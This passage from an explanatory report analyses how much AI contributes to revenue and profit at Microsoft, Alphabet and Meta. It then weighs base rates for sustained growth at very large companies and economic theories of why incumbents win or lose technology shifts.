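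AI explains part of this. Meta uses it to choose which posts and videos people see, which can keep them in the app longer, and to match advertisements to people likely to respond. In July 2025 the company told investors that newer models had raised conversions (purchases and other actions that follow an advertisement) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Its revenue grew 22% that quarter, so those improvements could account for only part of the growth. Advertising prices also rise when more businesses compete for the same space or when the dollar weakens. And Facebook was using machine learning to target advertisements years before ChatGPT, so some of what Meta now calls AI continues an older trend.

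Microsoft also earns more from each customer. In the quarter to September 2025, the number of business users paying for Microsoft 365, its package of office software, rose 6%, while revenue from its cloud version rose 17%, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. Revenue grew faster than users because of higher prices and more expensive versions, including some with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Revenue from home users rose 26%. Microsoft had added Copilot to the home version in early 2025 and raised the American price of a personal subscription from $70 to $100 a year. Australia's consumer regulator later sued the company, alleging that it had hidden the option to keep the old plan at the old price. Because many subscribers pay for Copilot without having asked for it, the extra revenue could be attributed to AI or to an ordinary price rise.

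AI subscriptions sold separately are still a small part of the business. Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for its business Copilot in January 2026, compared with more than 450 million for Microsoft 365. At the list price of $30 a month, those seats would bring in at most $5.4 billion a year, less than 2% of Microsoft's revenue. Alphabet reports AI subscriptions together with YouTube memberships, app sales and phones. This whole category brought in about $14.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about $1.4 billion from a year earlier, so AI subscriptions were not a main source of Alphabet's growth.

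### Cloud computing

The clearest gains from AI are in cloud computing. In the quarter to September 2026, Azure's revenue grew 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

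Google Cloud supplied most of Alphabet's revenue growth. Revenue was about $25 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Cloud accounted for $15.6 billion (62%) of that increase and Search for $6.8 billion (27%). Advertising's share of revenue fell from 72% to 64% in a year.

Not all cloud revenue comes from AI, because businesses have been moving ordinary databases and websites out of their own server rooms for more than a decade. For a time, Microsoft told analysts how much AI contributed to Azure's growth:

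| Quarter ending | Azure growth | Percentage points from AI | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 29% | 3 | 26 |
| March 2024 | 31% | 7 | 24 |
| September 2024 | 33% | 12 | 21 |
| March 2025 | 33% | 16 | 17 |

Azure's overall growth hardly changed, but the part that did not come from AI fell by about a third in eighteen months. In the March 2025 quarter, AI services, not counting Copilot, contributed 16 points of Azure's growth. That was worth roughly $2.3 billion, a little over a quarter of the $8.2 billion rise in Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft then stopped publishing the split, so no one outside the company can extend the table to the quarter when Azure grew 48%.

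Alphabet credits Google Cloud's growth to business demand for AI computing and software and to sales of its own AI chips, called TPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026). Chip sales may not recur, unlike the monthly payments from customers who rent computing power.

### What the companies disclose about AI revenue

None of the three companies reports AI revenue separately in its accounts. Microsoft came closest in January 2025, when it said its AI business was bringing in $13 billion a year, about 5% of its revenue. That figure was a run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, and Microsoft decided which sales to count. Meta reports advertising revenue without estimating how much of it depends on AI.

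Alphabet mostly publishes figures on how much its AI products are used. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app has passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, and that outside developers send nearly 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute through Alphabet's models. These figures don't show how much revenue the products bring in, because most users of a free app pay nothing and the price of a token varies widely between models.

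If a better model makes an advertisement 5% more likely to produce a sale, Meta's accounts record only advertising revenue, without separating AI's contribution. Meta could estimate the gain by running its old and new systems on similar groups of users, as it did for the Instagram and Facebook figures. But such tests measure one change at a time, so investors can't use them to work out what Meta's revenue would be without any AI.

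### Google Search and AI Mode

Google's search engine is the best case for studying how AI affects an older business. It earns money mainly when people click on advertisements beside the results. Google has added AI Overviews, which are written summaries above the ordinary links, and AI Mode, which lets people hold a conversation with the search engine instead and opened to all American users in May 2025. AI Mode could bring in new searches, or it could cause cannibalisation, the loss of a company's old sales to its own new product.

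For several quarters the features seemed to help. Search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025 and 19% in the first quarter of 2026. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, told investors that people loved the AI features and were "coming back to Search more". Growth was 17% again in the second quarter. It dropped to 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

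Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, although Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, notes that he gave no figure. The weakness was in clicks on advertisements, which rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The average price of a click rose 4% in both periods. Together, the third-quarter increases account for the 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). So advertisers were not paying less per click, but users were clicking on fewer advertisements per search. The click figures also include Gmail, Maps and Google's app store, but Search accounts for most of them.

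Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts that AI Mode currently earned less per search than the ordinary search engine, and that this had slowed revenue growth. He also blamed currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). He added that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google, while a minority replaced ordinary searches.

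Searches can increase without bringing Google more money. Suppose people make 100 ordinary searches, each worth $1 to Google. AI Mode then attracts 30 searches worth 40 cents each, of which 18 are new and 12 replace ordinary ones. Google now handles 118 searches, an increase of 18%, but it still earns $100, with $88 from the remaining ordinary searches and $12 from AI Mode.

More generally, if AI Mode handles N searches, a fraction c of them replace ordinary searches, and each earns a fraction m of what an ordinary search earns, then

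Change in revenue = N × (m − c), measured in ordinary searches

AI Mode adds to revenue when m is larger than c. Schindler's statement implies that c is below one half, so AI Mode would reduce revenue only if it earned less than half as much per search as ordinary search. Google has not published m. Schindler may have meant only that the rapid growth in searches brought in less money than similar growth would have in the past, which could be true even if AI Mode adds revenue.

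The formula may overstate Google's losses because it counts every replaced search as a loss. Some people who use AI Mode would have gone to ChatGPT if Google had offered only links, and Google would have earned nothing from them. The formula could also understate the losses if the searches that move to AI Mode are the ones where people compare products before buying, because those searches earn Google more than average.

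The slowdown in search revenue growth from 19% to 12% looks milder when 2025 is taken into account. Search revenue had grown about 10% in the first quarter of 2025, 12% in the second and 14.5% in the third, so each quarter of 2026 was measured against a stronger base than the one before. Growth over two years was about 31% in the first quarter of 2026, 31% in the second and 28% in the third.

Google is trying to raise m. It put advertisements in AI Mode in ten more countries in the week of its results (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*), and in the United States it is introducing advertisements that appear during longer conversations. Abu-Fadel reports that AI Mode searches are about three times as long as ordinary ones, which gives Google more information about what a person wants. Meta had a similar problem in 2022, when people moved from its older feeds to short videos that carried fewer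 advertisements, and it later narrowed the gap. A written answer may be harder to fill with advertisements than a stream of videos, because a person who has the answer has less reason to click.

### Alphabet's third-quarter profit

In the same results, Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion, but its net profit fell 24% to $26.5 billion, mainly because of changes in the estimated value of shares it owns in other companies. Accounting rules require Alphabet to include these changes in its net profit even if it has sold nothing. Xinhua reports a loss of $8.7 billion on the shares, compared with a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. The difference, more than $19 billion before tax, is larger than the whole fall in net profit. Many headlines treated that fall as a sign of trouble with AI, but one analyst quoted by Gerut linked the loss on the shares to Alphabet's stake in the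 rocket company SpaceX and called it "accounting noise". The previous year's gain was the same kind of noise, and it had made Alphabet look more profitable than its own business was.

The loss explains only part of the shortfall. It reduced earnings by 55 cents a share, to $2.12. Without the loss, earnings would have been $2.67, still well below the $3.02 that analysts had forecast (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*). Operating profit was also $2.6 billion lower than expected, which at Alphabet's usual tax rate accounts for about half of the remaining 35 cents.

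The 30% rise in operating profit also needs adjusting, because a $3.5 billion European fine reduced profit in the 2025 quarter, according to Quartz. Without that fine, operating profit rose by about 17%. The 2026 accounts include a smaller charge of $1.0 billion for other European fines, and excluding that as well would bring the rise to about 20%.

Google Cloud's operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. That increase is larger than the adjusted increase for the whole company, so all of Alphabet's underlying profit growth in this quarter came from cloud computing, and the rest of the company earned somewhere between 2% and 5% less than a year before. The rest includes Search and YouTube, but also Google's central AI research and its experimental businesses, so the decline does not prove that Search has become less profitable.

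### Would growth have faded without AI?

Strong results since 2023 could mean either that the older businesses were healthy and AI added to them, or that the older businesses were fading and AI replaced the lost growth. The totals in the accounts would look similar in both cases. The second explanation is close to what the critics say, except that the new growth turned out to be real.

The part of Azure's growth that Microsoft did not attribute to AI slowed from 26 to 17 points, which seems to favour the second history. But this does not show how fast Azure would have grown without AI. Microsoft was short of data-centre space and had to divide it between AI and ordinary customers. Businesses with fixed technology budgets may have postponed other projects to pay for AI. In both cases, ordinary cloud revenue would have grown faster without AI. AI may also have added to ordinary growth, because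 a company that comes to Azure for AI may rent storage and databases there too, and Microsoft would count those as ordinary growth.

By a rough estimate, AI accounts for more than half of Alphabet's recent growth, but without it the company would still have grown about twice as fast as the economy. Google Cloud grew 26% and Search about 8% in 2023, when generative AI contributed little to either. If both had grown at those rates in the year to the third quarter of 2026, with everything else unchanged, Alphabet's revenue would have risen by about 11% instead of 25%.

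That estimate is probably too high for a world without AI. It starts from 2025 revenue, which already included two years of AI sales. It also assumes that Google would have no rival chatbots to take its users, and that a company with $400 billion in yearly revenue could have kept growing as fast as it did at $300 billion.

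## How often do very large companies keep growing fast?

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among many comparable past cases. It gives a first estimate for a company before anything is known about its products or managers. Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016) collected base rates in *The Base Rate Book* because they thought executives and investors relied on their own experience and gave too little weight to what usually happens. The strong results at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta since 2023 make it easy to overlook base rates when judging these companies.

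### Why growth slows with size

A growth rate is new revenue divided by existing revenue, so the same amount of new revenue produces a lower growth rate as a company gets larger. McKinsey gives the example of a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue, which in effect has to create a $2 billion business every year to grow 6%. The amounts are much larger for the three companies here. The table shows what each needs to grow 15% a year for five years from its 2025 financial year revenue.

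| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue after five years | Total increase | Increase in first year | Increase in fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $282bn | $567bn | $285bn | $42bn | $74bn |
| Alphabet | $403bn | $810bn | $407bn | $60bn | $106bn |
| Meta | $201bn | $404bn | $203bn | $30bn | $53bn |

At 15% growth a year, each company would double its revenue in five years. Alphabet would then have more revenue than any company in the world had in 2025. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, and its increase would equal about a sixth of global advertising spending in 2025. All three companies grew faster than 15% in the first half of 2026.

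Large companies also tend to have growth rates closer to the average, because ordinary results in their other businesses dilute a great success in one. If a company consisted of n equal and unrelated businesses, the standard deviation of its growth (how widely results scatter around the average) would be smaller than that of a single business by a factor of √n. Among real companies, the standard deviation falls less with size than this formula predicts. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, examined the sales of US public companies from 1950 to 2024. Over five years, yearly growth had a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points among companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales, and 9.6 points among those that started with $8 billion to $12 billion. Companies in the second group are about three times as large, so if they had three times as many unrelated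 businesses, their standard deviation would have been about 6 points. A company's businesses evidently tend to rise and fall together, so some large companies can still grow unusually fast.

### Do fast growers stay fast?

In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok tested whether fast-growing companies keep growing fast. At the end of each year from 1951 to 1997, they selected all US companies with suitable accounts, about 2,900 in an average year, and followed them for up to ten years. They measured growth per share and assumed that shareholders reinvested their dividends.

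A company had a "run" if its growth beat the annual median in every year of the period. If growth were a matter of luck, half of all companies would beat the median in any one year, and 3.1% (1/2⁵) would do so five years in a row. For sales, 6.3% of surviving companies had a five-year run, about twice the share expected by luck. For earnings, 3.0% did, or 57 companies, compared with the 59 expected by luck.

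Past growth was also a weak predictor of future growth. Of the companies whose earnings growth had beaten the median three years in a row, 12.5% did so again over the next three years, exactly the rate expected from chance. For sales growth, the figure was 22.8%. Even Microsoft, then the best-known growth stock, failed to beat the median for earnings growth ten years in a row because it fell just below it in 1994.

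Sales growth can last longer than earnings growth because a company can keep sales rising by cutting prices or expanding into less profitable markets, both of which reduce the profit on each sale.

Later studies have challenged the result for earnings. One-off items in reported earnings, such as Microsoft's 2015 charges for its phone business, can hide a steady trend. Sloan and Wang (2023), in *Predictable EPS growth and the performance of value investing*, therefore repeated the test for 1998 to 2020 with recurring earnings, which leave out most one-off items. Brian Chingono of the investment firm Verdad also repeated it, with data for 1997 to 2022, in a presentation published as Ivey Business School's *Persistence and Predictability of Growth* (2026).

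| Study and companies | Five-year runs in sales | Five-year runs in profit | Profit measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, all | 6.3% | 3.0% | Earnings |
| Chan and colleagues, large | 7.5% | 2.2% | Earnings |
| Sloan and Wang, all | 10.3% | 3.8% | Recurring earnings |
| Sloan and Wang, large | 18.9% | 4.8% | Recurring earnings |
| Ivey Business School, all US | 5.9% | 4.7% | Profit before tax |
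| Expected from luck | 3.1% | 3.1% | |

Chingono concludes that growth still does not persist, although in his data runs of profit growth are 50% more common than chance predicts. His firm, Verdad, buys cheap shares in very small companies, so it has a commercial interest in the view that investors overpay for growth. Sloan and Wang emphasise the persistence they find, but fewer than 5% of large companies had a five-year run of growth in recurring earnings. Using ordinary earnings, they found that 2.8% of all companies had a five-year run, similar to what Chan and colleagues found.

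Large companies have pulled further ahead of small ones in sales growth, but a run of fast growth seems no better a guide to the next year than it used to be. ("Large" here means about as valuable as the top fifth of companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which includes hundreds of firms much smaller than Microsoft.) Both studies compare large companies with the median of all companies, and large ones now beat that median more often. In the first year of the test, 64% did so in the newer data, compared with 53% in the older. A company with a 64% chance every year would achieve a five-year run 10.5% of the time by luck, and one with a 53% chance would do so 4.3% of the time. The actual share in the newer data was 18.9%, and in both periods the actual share was about 1.8 times the share expected from luck.

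Growth may still be predictable from other information. Sloan and Wang explained about 25% of the variation in five-year earnings growth, compared with about 3% in the older study, mainly by using analysts' profit forecasts for the next two or three years. The 10% of companies whose earnings then grew fastest had started with a median P/E of about 37, compared with about 14 for the slowest 10%, so investors had partly anticipated the difference. Some of this predictability could come from companies recovering after a bad year, which is easier to predict than continued growth at a very large company.

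Chingono's data also suggest that analysts can identify fast-growing companies but overestimate their growth. Analysts expected the fifth of companies with the highest revenue forecasts to increase revenue by 19.4% a year for three years. Their revenue grew 15.4% a year, about twice as fast as the next group's. The fifth with the highest forecasts for profit before tax increased it by 21.6% a year, when analysts had expected 50.7%. Ivey Business School's *Boring Is Beautiful* (2026), a report on Chingono's talk, adds that profitability tends to last even though earnings growth does not. A company can therefore remain very profitable long after its growth has stopped justifying a growth company's P/E.

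### How fast can a company grow for ten years?

Chan and colleagues also measured growth over whole decades, which allows for a few bad years. Median earnings growth was about 10% a year. Subtracting 2.5 percentage points for reinvested dividends and 4 for inflation leaves about 3.5%, close to the growth of the US economy. Among large companies, only one in ten increased sales by more than about 16% a year, and the threshold for earnings was about the same. These figures cover only companies that survived the decade, so a company's odds at the start of the decade were somewhat worse.

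They used this record to judge share prices at the end of 1999, when companies with a forward P/E of 100 or so made up about 12% of the US market's value. Suppose such a company pays no dividends and its P/E falls to 20 over ten years.

1. If investors accept no return at all, the share price stays the same. Earnings then have to rise fivefold, or 17.5% a year.
2. If investors want 10% a year, the share price has to rise to 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59 times its starting level. Earnings have to rise to 5 × 2.59, or about 13 times theirs, which takes 29.2% a year.
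3. Only about one surviving company in twenty, of any size, had grown that fast for a decade. At 14.7% a year, which a quarter of companies achieved, the P/E would need 38 years to fall to 20 while investors earned their 10%.

In general, if the P/E changes from A to B over n years and investors require a return r, then

Required earnings growth = (1 + r) × (A/B)^(1/n) − 1

If a company's P/E falls from 30 to 20 over ten years, the company must grow 13.5% a year to give investors a 9% annual return. Just under a quarter of large companies in the study grew that fast, so buying at a P/E of 30 is a much less extreme bet than buying at a P/E of 100.

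By this standard, two of the three companies have just had an exceptional decade. Alphabet's revenue grew 18% a year from 2015 to 2025, above the 90th percentile for large companies. Meta's grew 27% a year, above the 98th percentile of 22%. Microsoft's grew 12% a year, closer to the median of 10.7%, though its dividends and share buybacks would raise its position.

The companies are now in a size class where such growth has been even rarer. MOI Global's *A World of Accelerating Growth* (2022) reports figures from *The Base Rate Book*, in 2015 dollars. Of companies that started with less than $325 million in revenue, 18.1% grew by more than 20% a year for ten years. The share was 3.0% for those that started with $1.25 billion to $2 billion, and zero for those above $50 billion, according to The Smart Investor's *A New World of Accelerating Growth*. Microsoft and Alphabet were already above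 $50 billion in 2015, and neither has since grown that fast for ten years. Meta's revenue was only $18 billion then, but now it too is above the threshold, at about three times that level after adjusting for inflation.

Amazon has come closest to breaking the pattern. In 2016, Mauboussin and his co-authors found that no company with more than $100 billion in sales had sustained growth in the mid-teens, according to The Smart Investor. Amazon's revenue was $136 billion that year. It grew 28% a year over the next five years and an average of about 20% a year over the nine years to 2025, helped a little by the purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods.

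### Testing the forecasts of OpenAI and Oracle

In 2025 OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan compared this with nearly 18,900 five-year periods for companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales. Those companies grew 7.0% a year on average, and none grew as fast as OpenAI projected.

They do not conclude that the forecast is impossible. Forecasters use small positive probabilities rather than zero, because someone who starts at zero can't raise the estimate in response to later evidence. One rule divides 3 by the number of cases, which gives 0.016% here. That is probably too low, because the periods overlap and the same company appears many times. Counting each of the 2,229 companies once gives 0.13%.

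New evidence should then change the estimate. OpenAI expected revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, an increase of about 250%. To reach its forecast of $200 billion in 2030, it would then need to grow 72.7% a year, a lower rate than before but from a higher starting point. Again, no company in the data had sustained that rate for five years, even among all those that started with at least $6.5 billion.

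Oracle, a database and cloud-computing company, forecast that revenue from its cloud infrastructure business would rise from $10 billion in its 2025 financial year to $166 billion in 2030, or 75% a year. No company that started with more than $5.6 billion in annual revenue had grown that fast for five years. Oracle had signed contracts for much of the revenue, which improves its chances, but customers must be able to pay and Oracle must finish the data centres on time. The comparison with whole companies is imperfect because the cloud business was only 17% of Oracle's revenue, and a division can draw on its parent's money and customers.

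Nvidia's results are a reason to take such forecasts more seriously. Its revenue rose from $16.7 billion in the year to January 2021 to about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, or 67% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan's data end in 2024, so they don't include this five-year period. AI has already produced one five-year growth rate close to those that OpenAI and Oracle need, from a larger starting point.

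### When should a base rate give way?

Bayes' theorem is the usual way to combine a base rate with new evidence. In its simplest form, the starting odds of success are multiplied by how many times more common the evidence is among companies that succeed than among those that fail. For example, if 5% of comparable companies grow 15% a year for five years, the starting odds are 1 to 19. If a large backlog of orders is three times as common among the companies that succeed, the odds for a company with such a backlog are 3 to 19, or a chance of about 14%, so failure is still much more likely.

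The starting figure depends on which past companies count as comparable. Many large companies since 1950 have made cars, refined oil or run shops, and had to add factories, refineries or staff as they grew. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, which is a good reason to expect digital companies to grow faster at a given size. Mauboussin examined this argument in a 2021 paper on intangible assets, such as software and brands. The cost advantage is weaker for AI, because every answer from a chatbot uses computing power. Microsoft is short of capacity at Azure, a limit it never faced in selling copies of Windows.

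Digital companies can also reach customers worldwide quickly, which raises the limit on their size but doesn't remove it, as Meta's shortage of new users shows.

Recent growth at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft is limited evidence for a separate base rate for digital giants, because companies get that label by succeeding. From 2020 to 2025, revenue grew 17% a year at Alphabet, from a base of $183 billion, 18% at Meta and just under 15% at Microsoft. Another five years at 15% would roughly continue that growth. But a list of technology giants drawn up in 2000 would have included IBM and Intel, whose revenue then grew less than 3% a year for a decade.

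Too few companies have also reached this size to provide a reliable base rate. Suppose 20 unrelated companies had started with more than $200 billion in revenue and none had grown 15% a year for five years. The true chance of success could still be as high as 14%, because at 14% all 20 would fail about 5% of the time. The historical record justifies low starting odds for the three companies, but it is too limited to distinguish a 2% chance from a 10% chance.

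### What happened to shareholders in the largest companies?

Even if a very large company keeps growing, shareholders who paid for faster growth may do badly. *Think Twice About Chasing the Biggest Stocks* (2026), from the investment firm Dimensional, covers 1927 to 2025 and compares the share performance of companies with the S&P 500 before and after they first ranked among the ten most valuable in the United States.

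| Period | Average yearly return compared with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| 10 years before joining | +12.0 points |
| 5 years before | +20.3 points |
| 3 years before | +27.2 points |
| 3 years after | +0.3 points |
| 5 years after | −1.7 points |
| 10 years after | −1.6 points |

The earlier returns are high partly because companies usually join the top ten after their share prices have risen a lot. The later shortfall was modest. If the index returned 10% a year for ten years, $100 would grow to $259 in the index and $224 in a share that returned 1.6 points less a year. The averages cover only 34 to 58 companies, so a few exceptional ones could change them.

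In *When stocks become too big to succeed*, Robert Arnott, who founded the investment firm Research Affiliates, found a larger shortfall. He compared the most valuable company in each of 12 sectors with the rest of its sector over a 58-year span. The leaders lagged by 3.3% a year over the following decade, or 28% in total. Most of them beat their sectors in only 6 of 49 starting years. Research Affiliates sells index strategies that give less weight to highly priced shares, so it benefits if investors accept this finding. The study also predates the recent success of the technology giants.

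Dimensional's averages have barely changed in recent years. In its *Large and in Charge*, which covers 1927 to 2019, the three-year average after a company joined was +0.7 points, and the five- and ten-year averages were negative. This is weak evidence about the past decade because the averages include only the years after a company first joins. Microsoft joined in the 1990s, so its gains since 2015 are excluded.

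Over the past decade, the old pattern failed for the technology giants but held for the other largest US companies. The ten most valuable US companies at the end of 2015 included Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and all five beat the S&P 500 over the next ten years. Before dividends, shares returned about 24% a year at Microsoft, 23% at Alphabet and 20% at Meta, compared with about 15% for the index including dividends. The other five companies, Berkshire Hathaway, ExxonMobil, General Electric, Johnson & Johnson and Wells Fargo, all lagged the index, though Berkshire did so only narrowly.

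The technology companies also kept their positions unusually well. Research Affiliates' *Alternative to a Manic AI Market* reports that at most two of the world's ten largest stocks at the start of each decade were still in the top ten a decade later. By contrast, all five technology companies from the 2015 list were still among the ten largest in the United States at the end of 2025.

Arnott expects large companies' returns to fall, and forecasts that S&P 500 shareholders will earn about a fifth of what they have earned since 2016 (Tully, 2026, *S&P 500 will return just 3% a year for the next decade*). The largest companies strongly affect that forecast because seven technology companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, made up nearly 35% of the index at the end of 2025, according to Research Affiliates' *Winning the Long Game with RAFI*.

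*Tesla and the Trillion-Dollar Question*, by the index provider MSCI, found that large, highly priced shares rarely went on to quintuple in value. Those that did tended to belong to very profitable companies that grew more slowly and invested more cautiously than other large, expensive ones. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are also very profitable, but their spending on AI is not cautious.

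## Why do established companies win some technology shifts and lose others?

Base rates don't explain why some very large companies have kept growing fast. New technologies are part of the reason, since a shift can revive one established company and ruin another. Economists have mostly asked whether established companies gain enough from a new technology to invest in it, while management researchers have asked why those that do invest often fail anyway. Their answers conflict in places, and each depends on conditions that may not hold for AI.

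### The cost of replacing an old product

Suppose a company earns 10 a year from a product with no competitors. It could launch a better product that would take the old one's customers and earn 14 a year. Launching it would add only 4 a year, because the company would lose the 10 it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect. An entrant has no old profits to lose, so everything it earns from a new product is a gain.

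Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, studied an invention that cuts the cost of making an existing product. Arrow compared a monopoly's gain from the invention with the gain of an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry, and proved that the inventor always gains more. If the invention is "drastic", meaning that the old method can no longer compete, the inventor earns everything a monopoly would earn with the new method. For example, if a monopoly earns 10 with the old method and would earn 14 with the new one, it gains only 4, while the inventor gains 14. With a smaller improvement, competition from the old method limits what the inventor can charge. The monopoly still gains less, because it keeps its price high and so has fewer sales on which to save money.

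In the example, the new product is better than the old one, but not by enough to drive it off the market. An entrant might earn 5 a year competing against the old product, while the incumbent would gain 4 a year by developing the new one itself. If development cost 4.5 a year, only the entrant would go ahead.

Arrow assumed that only the monopoly could invent for its own market, and thought that a company newcomers could displace was closer to a competitive firm. His result therefore applies to an incumbent that is safe from new competitors. Such a company may ignore improvements that an outsider would have pursued.

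### When a rival could launch first

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 by letting an entrant compete for the invention. In their model, the company that spends the most on research wins a patent, so the race works like an auction. If the entrant wins, it sells the new product, the incumbent continues to sell the old one, and each earns 5 a year. The incumbent earns 14 if it wins and 5 if it loses, so it will pay up to 9 a year to win. The entrant earns 5 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it will pay at most 5.

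In general, the incumbent outbids the entrant when

Incumbent's profit if it wins > incumbent's profit if it loses + entrant's profit if it wins

Here 14 is greater than 5 + 5. The condition usually holds because competition pushes prices down and shrinks the two companies' combined profit.

Winning can still leave the incumbent worse off. If it has to bid just over 5 a year, it keeps a little under 9, down from 10 before the technology appeared. Its shareholders would see higher spending and lower profit, although losing the auction would have cost them more.

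*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) lists the assumptions behind this result: the highest spender is almost certain to win, the patent gives perfect protection, there is no other way into the market, and the incumbent faces no competition for its old product. These conditions fit AI poorly. Researchers have published many of the basic methods, and several companies already sell competing models. An incumbent gains little by keeping out one entrant if another can enter anyway.

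An incumbent that cannot keep rivals out may gain from defending its business with its own version of the new product. If an entrant is certain to launch, and the incumbent would earn 7 a year with both products but only 5 with the old one, launching adds 2 a year. Managers who hold back to avoid cannibalising the old product would be trying to protect profits that the entrant will take anyway.

The calculation changes again if research can fail. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty can reverse Gilbert and Newbery's result, because an incumbent that invests little has some chance of keeping its old profits. A simplified version of the argument uses q for the chance that the rival succeeds if the incumbent does nothing. Without the new product, the incumbent can then expect to earn 10 − 5q a year on average. The product is therefore worth

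14 − (10 − 5q) = 4 + 5q

The incumbent's gain from investing is 4 if the rival has no chance of succeeding, as in Arrow, and 9 if the rival is certain to succeed, as in Gilbert and Newbery. The entrant's gain is 5, so the incumbent has less reason to invest than the entrant if the incumbent thinks the rival's chance is below 20%.

An entrant with a drastic innovation would take the whole market and earn 14, leaving the incumbent with nothing. The product is worth 4 + 10q to the incumbent, which is less than 14 unless the rival is certain to succeed. Reinganum's reversal holds for drastic innovations but only for some smaller ones. Gilbert notes that when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, an incumbent may invest more than twice as much as an entrant, even though research is uncertain. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) also describes the motive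 to pre-empt rivals as strongest when an innovation is not drastic. Incumbents are therefore likely to compete hardest for moderate improvements, while entrants outspend them on technologies that could make the incumbents' products obsolete.

### Buying the entrant or selling both products

Companies can also sell inventions after the race. If the entrant in the example wins, the new product is worth 5 a year to the entrant and 9 to the incumbent, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if companies can sell patents, entrants that are better at research always win the race. The incumbent can then buy the patent and keep its market.

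Gans and Stern (2000) add that an incumbent has a stronger bargaining position when it can threaten to copy a new technology. An incumbent therefore has a reason to keep a research department even if it expects to buy its new technology from others. Competition authorities may block an acquisition, however, because the extra profit from it comes from removing a competitor. Microsoft obtained OpenAI's technology through an investment and a licence instead of a takeover, which left OpenAI free to sell its own products to Microsoft's customers.

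An incumbent may also profit from selling the old and new products side by side. In the *Product Innovation Incentives* model, a monopoly gains more from introducing a higher-quality product than an outside competitor would. The monopoly can raise the price of the old product to steer customers towards the new one, whereas an entrant would have to compete against the old product. Arrow's result for cheaper production methods therefore doesn't automatically apply to a software company that adds an AI version to its range.

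### Why a willing incumbent may still fail

In these models, an incumbent and an entrant are equally able to use a new technology. The management researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued in 1986 that an incumbent's ability to do so depends on how the technology affects its existing skills. A competence-enhancing change builds on what established companies already know, while a competence-destroying change requires skills they do not have.

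*Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) gives electronic calculators as an example of a competence-destroying change. Manufacturers of electromechanical calculators knew how to design precise moving parts, which the new machines did not need. Their repair and sales networks also lost value, because electronic calculators were more reliable and ordinary office-equipment shops could sell them.

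Some incumbents have failed even though they had all the technical skills they needed. Xerox invented the main technologies of the plain-paper copier, but in the mid-1970s competitors began selling smaller and more reliable machines that required little new science. Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive model and lost half its market share in that time. In the 1950s the American electronics company RCA developed a prototype of a portable transistor radio but saw little reason to pursue it. Sony licensed technology from RCA and used the same kind of radio to enter the American market.

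Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explain such cases by distinguishing knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together, or its architecture. In their example of a company that makes large ceiling fans, a more powerful motor is an incremental improvement, while central air conditioning is a radical change that requires new components and new science. A portable fan is an architectural innovation. It also has a blade, a motor and a control system, but the motor now sits in the room, so its size, weight and noise affect the rest of the design in new ways.

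Established companies struggle to notice architectural change because their knowledge of how a product's parts fit together is built into their routines. The engineers who design the motor and the blade meet every week because those parts used to affect each other most. They have learned which information they can ignore and which solutions to try first. These habits save time while the design is stable, but the company may keep following them after the important connections have changed. It may even invest heavily in the new product while treating it as a small extension of the old one.

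In the 1970s, for instance, one carmaker used its usual methods to design a bonnet from a new lightweight steel. In testing, the bonnet vibrated with the engine. The methods had always worked with the old steel, but nobody knew quite why, so nobody expected the new steel to cause a problem.

An entrant has to learn the new architecture too, but it can organise itself around the new design from the start. Henderson and Clark studied makers of machines that print circuit patterns on computer chips. The industry went through four architectural changes, and a new entrant took the lead each time.

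### Why sensible managers turn a technology down

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued instead in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that incumbents often understand the new technology and may even build it first, but that their best customers don't want it.

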